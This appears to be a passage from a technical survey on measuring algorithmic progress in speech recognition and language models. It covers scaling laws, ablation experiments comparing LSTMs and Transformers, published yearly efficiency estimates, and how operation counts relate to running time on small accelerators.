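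Error rates later fell below Moore's floor. Most recognisers in Moore's time used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of hidden states, and described the sound of each state with a mixture of bell curves. Around 2011, researchers replaced the bell curves with deep neural networks, and error rates dropped suddenly. By 2017, IBM's system was well below Moore's floor on both Switchboard and CallHome. The levelling-off that Moore saw was real, but it was a limit of the systems people were building, not of the task. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) warns that Grace's findings stop in 2013 and that machine learning had progressed faster since then.

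Progress also looks slower in percentages than on other scales. The error rate on Switchboard fell from more than 45% in 1996 to IBM's 5.5% 21 years later, a drop of three halvings, although the test recordings were not the same. At a steady rate of halving, the error rate would fall by over 20 points in the first seven years and by about 6 in the last seven. Grace notes more generally that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other measure.

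In two studies that Grace cites, the error rate on broadcast news fell linearly as training data grew exponentially. Moore extrapolated such lines in 2003 and found that they reached zero errors at between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings. A Facebook team has since trained recognisers on 2.2 million hours, mostly with transcripts produced by another recogniser, but speech recognition still makes errors.

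In a project published on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peñaloza reviewed about 170 speech papers from 2016 to 2023 to try to relate error rates to the amount of computation used. Most of the papers reported neither the number of operations nor enough detail to estimate it, so Peñaloza could only fit trends in error rate against publication date. Across 48 results on the harder half of LibriSpeech, the error rate falls by about one percentage point every ten months, but publication date explains only 35% of the variation. The fitted line would also reach zero errors in less than ten years.

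### Why the record cannot isolate the software

Successive entries in an error-rate history usually differ in method, model size, training data and hardware all at once. *OWLS* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of model size alone, using speech models with the same design, settings and data but different numbers of parameters. The average error rate on six English test sets fell from 12.1% for the model with 0.25 billion parameters to 6.3% for the one with 9 billion. If these models were entries in a historical table, the error rate would nearly halve without any improvement in the method.

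Grace subtracts the contribution of hardware in other fields where she knows roughly how fast computers improved. Doing the same for speech requires knowing how much an old system's error rate falls when it gets more computing power. The historical record doesn't contain this information, because few people went back to an old system and trained a larger version of it.

### Acoustic model, language model and search

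"The algorithm" is also harder to define in speech recognition than in image classification. A conventional recogniser has an acoustic model that turns sound into probabilities, a language model that scores word sequences, and a decoder that searches for the best transcript. Improving any of them can lower the error rate, and extra work in one can partly make up for weakness in another. Newer systems often train a single network to replace the first two, but they still need a decoder.

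Chen and colleagues tested this trade-off by giving models of different sizes roughly the same amount of computing for recognition. Smaller models could spend it on a wider *beam search*, which keeps several candidate transcripts alive instead of one. These are the results on LibriSpeech's harder half:

| Parameters (billion) | Candidates kept | Operations (trillion) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
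| 0.25 | 10 | 48.7 | 8.33% |
| 2 | 4 | 36.2 | 4.69% |
| 4 | 2 | 42.3 | 4.52% |
| 9 | 1 | 47.7 | 4.52% |

The smallest model is far behind even with ten candidates. But the 4-billion-parameter model matches the error rate of the 9-billion one with 11% fewer operations, a small efficiency gain. Someone who compared all four models with one candidate each would have missed this gain.

*Transformer in Action* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of acoustic model at Facebook. The older kind, an LSTM, reads the sound in order and keeps a running summary. The newer kind, the Emformer, is a transformer that can process sound as it arrives. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to relate each moment directly to other moments. Both models had about 60 million parameters and ran on the same type of processor. Speed is given as a *real-time factor*, the processing time divided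 by the length of the recording. The delay is how long the model waits for further sound before producing output.

| Acoustic model | Training data (hours) | Delay (ms) | Error rate, requests with names | Error rate, other requests | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4,700 | 120 | 10.89% | 5.43% | 0.194 |
| Emformer | 4,700 | 140 | 8.05% | 3.94% | 0.227 |
| Emformer | 4,700 | 80 | 8.21% | 4.12% | 0.276 |
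| Emformer | 47,000 | 80 | 6.83% | 4.05% | 0.275 |

With a similar delay, the Emformer makes about a quarter fewer errors than the LSTM and takes 17% more time. It is clearly the better model, but the table doesn't give an efficiency gain, because the two never have the same error rate. Finding one would mean shrinking the Emformer until it made as many errors as the LSTM, or enlarging the LSTM. The last two rows use the same method with different amounts of data. Ten times as much data removed 17% of the errors on requests with names, but only 2% on other requests.

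The Emformer was slightly slower than the older model in the previous application, but it was much faster for video captions, where the recogniser can wait up to about a second. The older captioning model reads each stretch of sound both forwards and backwards. The Emformer's real-time factor was two to three times lower than that model's, and it also made fewer errors.

Real-time factors also reflect gains that don't show up in an operation count. Wang and colleagues stored the parameters as 8-bit integers, which doubled the speed of the networks and raised the number of errors by about 1.2%. The networks still perform the same number of multiplications, but with shorter numbers.

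### LSTMs and transformers at different sizes

*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) comes closest to measuring a compute-equivalent gain in speech. Droppo and Elibol, who worked at Amazon, had 23,000 hours of untranscribed voice commands. They trained networks to predict the next few slices of sound in a recording, a task other researchers use to prepare networks for speech recognition. The loss, the measure of error in training, was the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual values.

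They trained LSTMs and transformers with different numbers of layers and plotted each network's loss against the operations used so far. A small network improves quickly at first and then stalls, while a larger one starts more slowly and eventually overtakes it. The lower edge of all the curves is the *compute-efficient frontier*, the best loss that any size of network reaches with a given amount of computing C. Droppo and Elibol describe it with the equation

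L(C) = L∞ + (K/C)^a

Here L∞ is the irreducible loss, which more computing cannot remove, and K is a constant. The exponent a is 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. L∞ is 0.306 for both, which suggests that it reflects the unpredictability of the recordings rather than a weakness of either design.

The exponents apply only to the reducible loss, L(C) − L∞. Doubling the computing lowers this part by 10.9% for LSTMs and about 12.7% for transformers. To halve it, an LSTM needs 63.5 times as much computing and a transformer 33.7 times. (The paper sometimes calls these reductions in the "objective function", but they are true only of the part above 0.306.)

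The LSTMs do better at small sizes, and the transformers' steeper slope means that they eventually become more efficient. Suppose that the frontiers cross at an amount of computing C*. The earlier rule for two curves with different exponents then applies to the reducible loss, and the compute-equivalent gain for an LSTM with C operations is

f(C) = (C/C*)^(1 − 0.167/0.197) ≈ (C/C*)^0.152

| Computing used by the LSTM | Gain from the transformer |
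|---|---|
| C*/1,000 | 0.35 |
| C* | 1 |
| 1,000 C* | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 C* | 8.2 |

To match an LSTM that uses a thousandth of C*, a transformer needs nearly three times as much computing. The factors are larger when we start from the transformer's computing instead. An LSTM needs 3.5 times as much computing to match a transformer that uses 1,000 C*, and 12 times as much to match one that uses a million C*.

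These figures are much less certain than they look. Droppo and Elibol don't say where the frontiers cross, but they write that the transformer will become more efficient if the trends continue, so the crossing may lie beyond the networks they trained. Either way, a million C* is a long extrapolation, because their models covered about two orders of magnitude in size. The gain also depends on the ratio of two similar exponents, so small errors in either one change it substantially. If the transformer's exponent were 0.187 instead of 0.197, the gain at a million C* would be 4.4, not 8.2.

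The asymptote, L∞, is another weak point, because a different value would change both slopes. A separate formula in the paper, for fully trained transformers, puts L∞ at 0.316. Under that formula, the lowest achievable loss is about 0.335 with 180 hours of data and about 0.317 with 11,500 hours. These losses differ so little because most of the loss is irreducible, yet the two estimates of L∞ are themselves 0.010 apart. Droppo and Elibol suspect that the true values are identical and attribute the gap to limited precision.

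Droppo and Elibol also did not measure word error rates. The gain would carry over to recognition if two networks of different design with the same loss always had the same error rate, but they left that question to future work. Their experiment does support the direction of the effect, since the older LSTM did better at small sizes and the newer transformer improved faster as size increased. Experiments with language models also show a steeper curve for transformers. The LSTM might well be the better choice for speech recognition on a very old computer.

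### Word error rate and size in OWLS

Chen and colleagues did measure word error rates. OWLS consists of 13 models with 0.25 to 18 billion parameters, trained on up to 360,000 hours of speech in 150 languages. For any one language, a simple power law predicts the error rate from the size of the model very well, explaining about 95% of the variation:

word error rate = β × N^(−a)

N is the number of parameters, and β and a are constants fitted separately for each language. No single curve of this kind works for the amount of data. The hours of data available in a language explain only about half of the differences between languages, partly because spelling follows pronunciation more closely in Spanish than in English.

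Unlike Droppo and Elibol's equation, this one has no floor, so it predicts that a large enough model would make no errors. The results on the six English test sets already fit it poorly. From 0.25 to 2 billion parameters, an eightfold increase, the average error rate fell by about 41%. At that pace, it should have fallen by a further 32% from 2 to 9 billion, but it fell by 11%. Wrong reference transcripts are one likely reason, since VoxPopuli is among the six sets. On the easier half of LibriSpeech, the error rate did not improve between the 9-billion model (1.9%) and the 18-billion one (2.0%).

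Chen and colleagues tracked each model's average error rate in English, Spanish and Turkish against the compute used in training. Small models reached low error rates with the fewest operations, as in Droppo and Elibol's experiment. Training compute explained about 82% of the variation in final error rate, less than model size did.

With model size fixed at 1 billion parameters, recognition improved for most languages as the training set grew from 11,000 to 180,000 hours, but it levelled off early for several and got worse for a few. Doubling the set with recordings from a different source, YODAS, brought large improvements in languages that had stalled, such as Korean, Polish and Dutch. Two systems trained on the same number of hours may therefore have had data that differed considerably in usefulness.

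OWLS uses one design throughout, so it traces a single scaling curve and doesn't measure algorithmic progress. It does show how much compute it takes to reduce errors, which the historical record does not. All the models used the same training settings, so training compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Nearly halving the English error rate took about 36 times as much compute, well above the factor of ten in the earlier hypothetical example. At that rate, a scoring quirk that hides 10% of one system's errors would look like about a 1.8-fold efficiency gain.

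### Fixed error targets in AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, sets fixed target error rates for speech recognition. Entrants receive a network, a dataset and a target, and may change only how they adjust the parameters and how they select and group the training examples. The benchmark measures how long training takes to reach the target on fixed hardware. Two of its tasks train speech recognisers on LibriSpeech. One uses DeepSpeech, a mainly recurrent design that dates back to 2014, and has a target word error rate of 12.0%. The other uses the Conformer, a 2020 design that combines convolution with attention, and has a target of 8.6%.

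*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition. On the Conformer, the standard algorithm needed 90% of the time allowed and the fastest entry needed 71%, making it 1.27 times as fast. On DeepSpeech, they needed 65% and 57%, a ratio of 1.14. These are efficiency gains at a fixed error rate, but they reflect only improvements in the training algorithm. The network, which accounts for much of the gain in image recognition, stays the same.

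*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a later round with stricter rules, under which each entry had to use the same settings for all nine tasks. Only two of the 13 entries reached the Conformer target in time, and only two reached the DeepSpeech target. The winning entry reached both, but its measured training time was sensitive to the choice of target. When the organisers made the targets 10% easier, its training time fell by 28% for the Conformer and by 45% for DeepSpeech.

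The programming framework also mattered. None of the seven entries written in JAX reached either speech target, even with the easier goals. The PyTorch entries took less than a third as long per training step as the standard JAX entry on both speech tasks. Batch sizes differed, so the steps are not strictly comparable, but a difference this large could completely hide a 1.27-fold algorithmic gain. This is a good reason to count operations as well as seconds when studying algorithms.

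### The missing experiment

Grace suggested in 2013 that researchers obtain old algorithms and run them on modern hardware. In speech, such a study could start with a hidden Markov system from the 2000s, which existing toolkits can still train, then add one of the first deep-network systems, from around 2011, followed by an LSTM system, a Conformer and a current design. Each should use the language model and decoder of its time, because the whole system produces the transcript. Further runs could swap one part at a time. As in image recognition, the share of the improvement credited to each part would depend on the order in which the parts were swapped.

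Every system would need the same recordings and transcripts for training, and every language model the same text. OWLS shows why matching only the number of hours of audio would not be enough. The researchers should train each design at several sizes, since the standard version of a new design may be larger than an easy target requires. They should also put equal effort into tuning each design.

New recordings would be the safest test set, with carefully checked transcripts and scoring rules that accept "1984" in digits or words. The first target should be an error rate that the oldest system reaches well before its learning curve flattens. A target on a flat stretch, like AlexNet's, would inflate every later gain. Two or three stricter targets would show whether the gain grows with difficulty. If an old system can't reach one of them at any size, the study should report the gain at that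 target as undefined.

Hernandez and Brown's formula gives the training compute if seconds of audio replace images. For example, a network with 60 million parameters that takes 25 steps per second of audio, with two operations per parameter at each step, performs about 3 billion operations per second of audio. Training takes three times as many, so 100 epochs on 1,000 hours would require about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP. That is 12 times the compute of their AlexNet run but modest by current standards, so a lack of computing power is unlikely to have prevented such a study. Rebuilding the old systems and tuning them fairly would probably be the larger job.

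For comparison with chess, the study would also need the inference compute per second of audio, including the language model and the search. It should report processor time and memory on one fixed machine alongside FLOP, because a decoder mostly looks up and compares stored values, and FLOP alone would be misleading.

AlgoPerf's training logs may already contain a small part of the answer. The Conformer has to pass DeepSpeech's target error rate of 12.0% on its way to 8.6%, and both networks train on the same recordings. Multiplying the number of steps each network takes to first reach 12.0% by its operations per step would give the computation each needs, and the ratio would be the gain between a design from 2014 and one from 2020. Both would benefit from modern training algorithms, and the comparison would not cover the systems before deep networks, where the largest change probably lies.

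## Language models: why measured gains depend on the amount of computing

Most evidence about algorithmic efficiency now comes from language models, partly because their basic score is finer than a count of right answers. A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the loss on that token falls from 1.61 to 0.92, even if the model's top prediction is still a different token and its accuracy has not changed. Developers also train the same design at many sizes, because small runs help them plan expensive large ones. Those runs produce the scaling curves that are scarce in speech recognition.

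Part of the loss is irreducible, because no model can predict every word of a text. Two models' losses are comparable only if both models are tested on the same text, split into the same tokens.

### From translation to a regression over published models

Hernandez and Brown calculated two early figures for machine translation from published training runs, without retraining anything. Seq2Seq, a 2014 program built from LSTMs, took about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. Three years later, the smaller version of the original Transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, and its developers reported that it had matched Seq2Seq at translating English into French about 20% of the way through:

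4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) = 61

The same calculation for GNMT, Google's 2016 system, gives a factor of 9 in one year. The computing needed therefore halved every four months in this comparison and every six in the other, against 16 months for image recognition. Both comparisons include the old system's whole training run but only the part of the new system's run needed to reach the target, which may inflate the gain, as with AlexNet.

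*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, covers a longer period with a statistical method like the one Erdil and Besiroglu used for images. Ho and colleagues collected published losses on three standard test texts for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, and fitted equations of this form:

L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. A, B, α and β are the constants of an ordinary scaling law. Better methods make each parameter more effective at rate a and each token more effective at rate b. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate a + b.

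They tried about 90 variants of the equation and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fit. In the conference version of the paper, the required compute halves every 6.1 months under the preferred variant and every 7.5 months when all the variants are pooled, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 22.5 months. An earlier version gave 8.4 months for the preferred variant. These figures are close to the nine months that Erdil and Besiroglu found for images, and just as uncertain.

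Halving every 7.5 months for the nine years from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. This figure, now the standard reference point, is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues point out that no gain of even 10,000-fold appears in their data. They doubt that early researchers trained language models with enough computing for such a large saving to show up.

They also warn that the calculation ignores scale dependence. Some of their variants let the scaling exponents change over time, and these predicted the results about as well as the variants with a constant gain. The published results therefore aren't enough to tell whether a method reduces the computing needed by the same factor at every scale or by a larger factor at large scale.

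### Better methods and bigger budgets

Another difficulty, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge, is that better methods and larger models tended to arrive together. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) works out how this affects the estimate. The equation assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year. In practice, some have better methods than others, and each decides how much computing to use after seeing how well its methods work in small tests.

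If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, the fit attributes improvements from the methods to the data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. The estimate is too high if laboratories with better methods use less data because they are already ahead. In Whitfill's simulations, which used the dataset sizes and dates of the real models, a true gain in data efficiency of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between quality and data was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5.

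One piece of evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimated rate of progress is too high. Their fit gives a β of about 0.04, while experiments that hold the method fixed give about 0.37. Because β is in the denominator of the estimated rate, Whitfill suggests, as a first pass, that the rate could be about nine times too high. Ho and colleagues attribute their low value to the scale of the models in their dataset, and Whitfill agrees that the two results could differ for many reasons.

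Gains compound, so dividing the yearly rate by nine reduces the total gain to its ninth root. If this correction applied to parameters as well as data, the total gain over nine years would fall from a factor of 22,000 to about 3. Experiments with even very small models have since found larger gains, so the full correction must be too large.

Whitfill's premise that laboratories differ has stronger support. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Improvements shared by the whole industry contributed only a factor of 7.5 over the period studied, while the compute used at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold.

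### Removing innovations one at a time

As a remedy, Whitfill suggests running experiments in which the researcher, not the laboratory, decides how much computing each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues did this on a small scale. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose that target because it was the lowest loss every version could reach.

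| Modern component | Alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU units | GeLU units | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of rescaling (RMSNorm) | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
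| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

These gains don't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together to imitate a Transformer of 2017, they measured a 1.33-fold combined gain, compared with the 3.55-fold gain predicted from the separate results. When they included the change from an LSTM to a Transformer, the measured gain was 7.9-fold and the predicted gain was 21.7-fold.

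Their explanation is that the parts of a modern model are suited to each other. A modern car with a Model T engine would probably be slower than a Model T, so a test that swapped only the engine would exaggerate how much engines alone have improved. The measurements also depend on the procedure: the figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many runs, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7 and 5.9.

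Some innovations were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies:

- a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token
- about 3 for better training data
- about 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens

Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a total of about 76 for the small-scale experiments. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is 290 times as large.

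### The Transformer's steeper curve

To find out whether scale explains the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. Both kinds learned from the same collection of web text, and each had its own search for good learning rates. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted a power law to the best results at each amount of computing C:

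LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Modern Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The imitation 2017 Transformer has an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, and changing the optimiser hardly affected the slope. So the smaller innovations seem to reduce the computing needed by roughly the same factor at every size, while the Transformer itself reduces it by a larger factor as the amount of computing grows.

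At a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer, and at 2.5 it needs 29 times as much. On the fitted curves, lowering the loss from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about 100 times as much computing for the LSTM, but only about 27 times as much for the Transformer. Droppo and Elibol's networks for predicting sound show the same difference in slope.

The other scale-dependent change is in how to divide computing between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of any extra computing for larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. The two rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested, but their recommendations differ more as the amount of computing increases, so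 switching to the newer rule saves more. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this saving from the published formulas without training any models.

They then extrapolated all the gains to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model. Because the gains multiply, the last column gives each one's share of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of log gain |
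|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes with a constant gain | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain is only a factor of about 20. Moore's law gives a factor of 32 in a decade, so for someone training very small models, hardware may have improved more than algorithms.

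Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is about 6.5 times the total of 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokens or many small innovations could account for the difference. But the 22,000 covers nine years, while Gundlach and colleagues start the comparison in 2012. If the computing needed halved every eight months for eleven years, the gain would be about 93,000, leaving a factor of 28 unexplained.

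### Small models, long extrapolations and the LSTM baseline

The largest models in these experiments used between 1 × 10^17 and 2 × 10^17 FLOP, by the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token. The extrapolation to 2023 therefore covers nearly five orders of magnitude. Even the factor of 29 probably needs a little extrapolation, because the LSTM's fitted curve reaches that target only at about 8 × 10^17 FLOP.

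A small error in slope greatly changes the estimate over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. This changed the total gain from 3,360 to 485 in one case and 35,860 in the other. The scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain, so that finding is more certain than the size of the total.

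Two independent figures support the first part of the extrapolation. The fitted curves predict a gain of about 70 for an LSTM trained with as much computing as Seq2Seq. The translation comparison gave 61, although translation is a different task. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an estimate by Sanderson and colleagues of 20 to 50 at around 10^19 FLOP. No independent figure tests the remaining three orders of magnitude, because nobody has trained an LSTM language model on that scale.

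Ho and colleagues' own estimate for the Transformer is much lower, at 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. This is weak evidence against scale dependence, because in their equation the Transformer can only reduce the reducible loss by a fixed percentage, and the gain this implies barely changes between 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP.

The choice of LSTM is a more serious concern. Gundlach and colleagues used a single-layer network based on a strong recipe from 2017. They found that a second layer made it worse, and they improved the recipe by leaving out *dropout*, which randomly switches off units during training. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. If better settings would help the larger LSTMs most, the LSTM's true curve is steeper than measured and the Transformer's advantage grows more slowly. The LSTM may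 also have been at a disadvantage because its training passed corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer learned from stretches of 128.

The measured gain also depends on which model's computing is held fixed. On the fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much computing to match an early Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but an early Transformer could match an LSTM trained with that amount using only about 230 times less. Gundlach and colleagues' figures correspond to the larger factor, since 352 × 3.7 is about 1,300, although their definition of f(C) would give the smaller one.

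The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year without any new invention, only because each model uses more computing than the last. Compared with ordinary Transformers, it stays at a factor of 2.

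*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates an extreme case of scale dependence with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, and any further improvement in A achieves nothing until T grows. The paper considers the experiments conclusive that progress has favoured large scales. Given their size and the doubts about the LSTM, "strongly suggestive" would be a fairer description.

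### What the yearly estimates measure

Published estimates for language models run from about 2 to 60 times a year. They look contradictory mainly because they measure different things.

| Source | What becomes cheaper | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Training to a fixed loss | about 3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, rebuilt from experiments and extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 |
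| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training to a fixed level on many benchmarks | 6 (range 1 to 50) |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | The cheapest training yet to reach a benchmark score | 16 to 60 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model, after removing cheaper hardware | about 3 |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues, places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. To estimate how much capability rises with computing alone, it uses three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. This largely keeps the effect of better methods out of the estimate, but the result depends on the generation used. Efficiency is estimated to improve 4-fold a year using LLaMA 2, 5-fold using the original LLaMA and 20-fold using LLaMA 3.1. The calculation also assumes that the gain is the same at every scale, because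 there was too little data to test this.

The central estimate of 6 is based on the models that were the most capable when they appeared. It rises to about 9 if the calculation instead follows the models with the best algorithms for their amount of computing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) also follows the most efficient models. For each score on a general index of model quality, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that score with less training compute than any before them. The median result is a 16-fold gain a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives 60. The author forecasts a 20-fold gain for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

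In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author responds to doubts about particular models by noting that the gain is still 16-fold to 26-fold at three score levels that don't include them. There are other reasons the figure is high. It includes improvements made after the main training, while the estimates based on loss do not. Newer models are also more likely to reason at length before answering. Ho and Berg, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, estimate that this has the same effect as using about ten times the training compute, but each answer then takes much more computing, which an estimate based on training compute leaves out. Developers may also have tuned newer models to the benchmarks, as they have in speech recognition.

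The price estimate is the only one in the table that, like the chess comparison, concerns running a model. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues used open models because competing companies can all offer them, which reduces the distortion from changing profit margins. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes their result of about 3 times a year alongside Ho and colleagues' halving every eight months and a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The price estimate covers running models while Ho and colleagues' figure covers training them, so the agreement between them is only limited reassurance.

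The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a yearly efficiency improvement of 2 to 6 times, a range it takes from a 2024 study. The range matches the interval in the earlier version of Ho and colleagues' paper, so it is probably not independent evidence. Epoch AI's 2026 review puts the improvement at several times a year and possibly ten or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly an order of magnitude. It also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better data, on which Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments. In one large comparison they cite, most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, while the creators of a new one claimed a factor of 10.

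### A modern method on an old machine

If gains grow with computing, a factor measured on today's largest models says little about what the same methods could have done on a computer from the 1990s. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the modern Transformer give a rough idea:

| Training compute used by the LSTM (FLOP) | Gain from the Transformer |
|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1.0 |
| 10^16 | 7 |
| 10^19 | 49 |
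| 10^22 | 340 |

Only the second row lies within the range of the experiments. The first row extrapolates downwards by a factor of a thousand, and the trends may well change over that distance. A computer that performs 10 million floating-point operations a second, roughly a desktop of the mid-1990s, needs 12 days for 10^13 operations and 32 years for 10^16. On that machine, a programmer who knew the design of the Transformer would have gained little or nothing by training one instead of an LSTM. Some of the smaller innovations would still have helped, if their gains stay constant down to that scale.

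Modern chess software also has a smaller lead over older programs on very slow machines, and Karpathy's tiny Vision Transformer did worse than an older type of network. But a low gain for one modern method doesn't limit the gain from software as a whole. A programmer can always keep the old method, so the gain from the best available software is never below 1. Researchers have also put little effort into methods for such small amounts of computing, so better ones may exist.

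The prediction is different if a large modern computer trains the model and the old machine only runs it. The full gain from large-scale training is then available, and the old machine performs only the operations needed to run the finished model. The number of operations per token is roughly proportional to the model's number of parameters. The change from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's shows how far training and inference gains can differ. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP of training, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use give a model of about 50 billion parameters under Kaplan's rule. Under Chinchilla's rule, a model of about 3 billion parameters reaches the same loss. It needs 3.7 times less computing to train and about 15 times less to run.

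Ho and colleagues caution that they found no compelling evidence that modern methods can make extremely small models as good as much larger ones, now or in the future. For an old machine, the size of the smallest model that can reach the target therefore matters more than the total gain in training efficiency.

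## Fixing the hardware: operations, time, memory and very small machines

A program that needs fewer operations runs faster on an old machine only if arithmetic is the bottleneck. The machine may instead lack memory, or spend most of its time waiting for data. The result of an efficiency comparison therefore depends on what counts as "the same hardware".

The studies of chess, solvers and recognition measure efficiency in at least four ways. Fichte and colleagues ran old and new SAT solvers on the same physical machines. The DAWNBench contests compared running times and costs on whatever machines the entrants chose. Hernandez and Brown compared operation counts because arithmetic speed had usually limited their own experiments before memory or communication did. An operation count is the easiest of these measures to reproduce because it is the same on every computer.

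Even an operation count can be ambiguous by a factor of two. Nearly all of a network's arithmetic consists of multiply-adds, which multiply an input by a parameter and add the product to a running total. Some researchers count a multiply-add as one operation and others as two. Hernandez and Brown's figure of 0.57 billion for MobileNet v1 matches the usual count of its multiply-adds, so their totals would double under the strict definition of a FLOP. The ratios, including the factor of 44, would stay the same.

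Running time can disagree with the operation count by much more than that. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) collected speeds for image networks on small accelerators, chips built to run neural networks. One of the networks, ResNet-50, has 25.6 million parameters and performs about 4 billion multiply-adds per image. Another, MobileNetV2, was designed for phones three years later. It has 3.4 million parameters and performs about 300 million multiply-adds per image.

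| | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-50 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-adds (millions) | 300 | 4,000 | 13 |
| Time on a Hailo-8 (ms) | 0.39 | 0.73 | 1.9 |
| Time on a Jetson Nano (ms) | 12.1 | 28.5 | 2.4 |
| Time on a Coral USB (ms) | 3.0 | 42.2 | 14 |

On the Coral, the two networks classify ImageNet photographs almost equally well (73.2% and 73.6%), so MobileNetV2 represents a 13-fold reduction in operations and a 14-fold reduction in time on that device. On the other two devices, it reduces time only about twofold. It is also 3.8 percentage points less accurate than the other network on the Hailo-8, so the true gain there is even smaller.

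### A lower bound on running time

A simple bound explains most of these differences. If a program performs F operations and moves B bytes of data, on a machine that performs at most P operations a second and moves at most W bytes a second, then

running time ≥ the larger of F/P and B/W

The bound uses the larger of the two times, not their sum, because a well-written program can fetch the next data while processing the data it already has.

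The Coral performs up to 4 trillion operations a second, so ResNet-50's arithmetic (8 billion operations, counting multiplications and additions separately) needs only 2 ms. But the chip has room for only about 8 MB of parameters, and ResNet-50 has 25.6 MB even at one byte each. The other 17.6 MB probably have to cross the USB cable again for every picture. At USB 3's maximum of about 500 MB a second, that takes 35 ms, not far below the measured 42.2 ms. MobileNetV2's 3.4 MB of parameters fit on the chip, so only the picture has to cross the cable.

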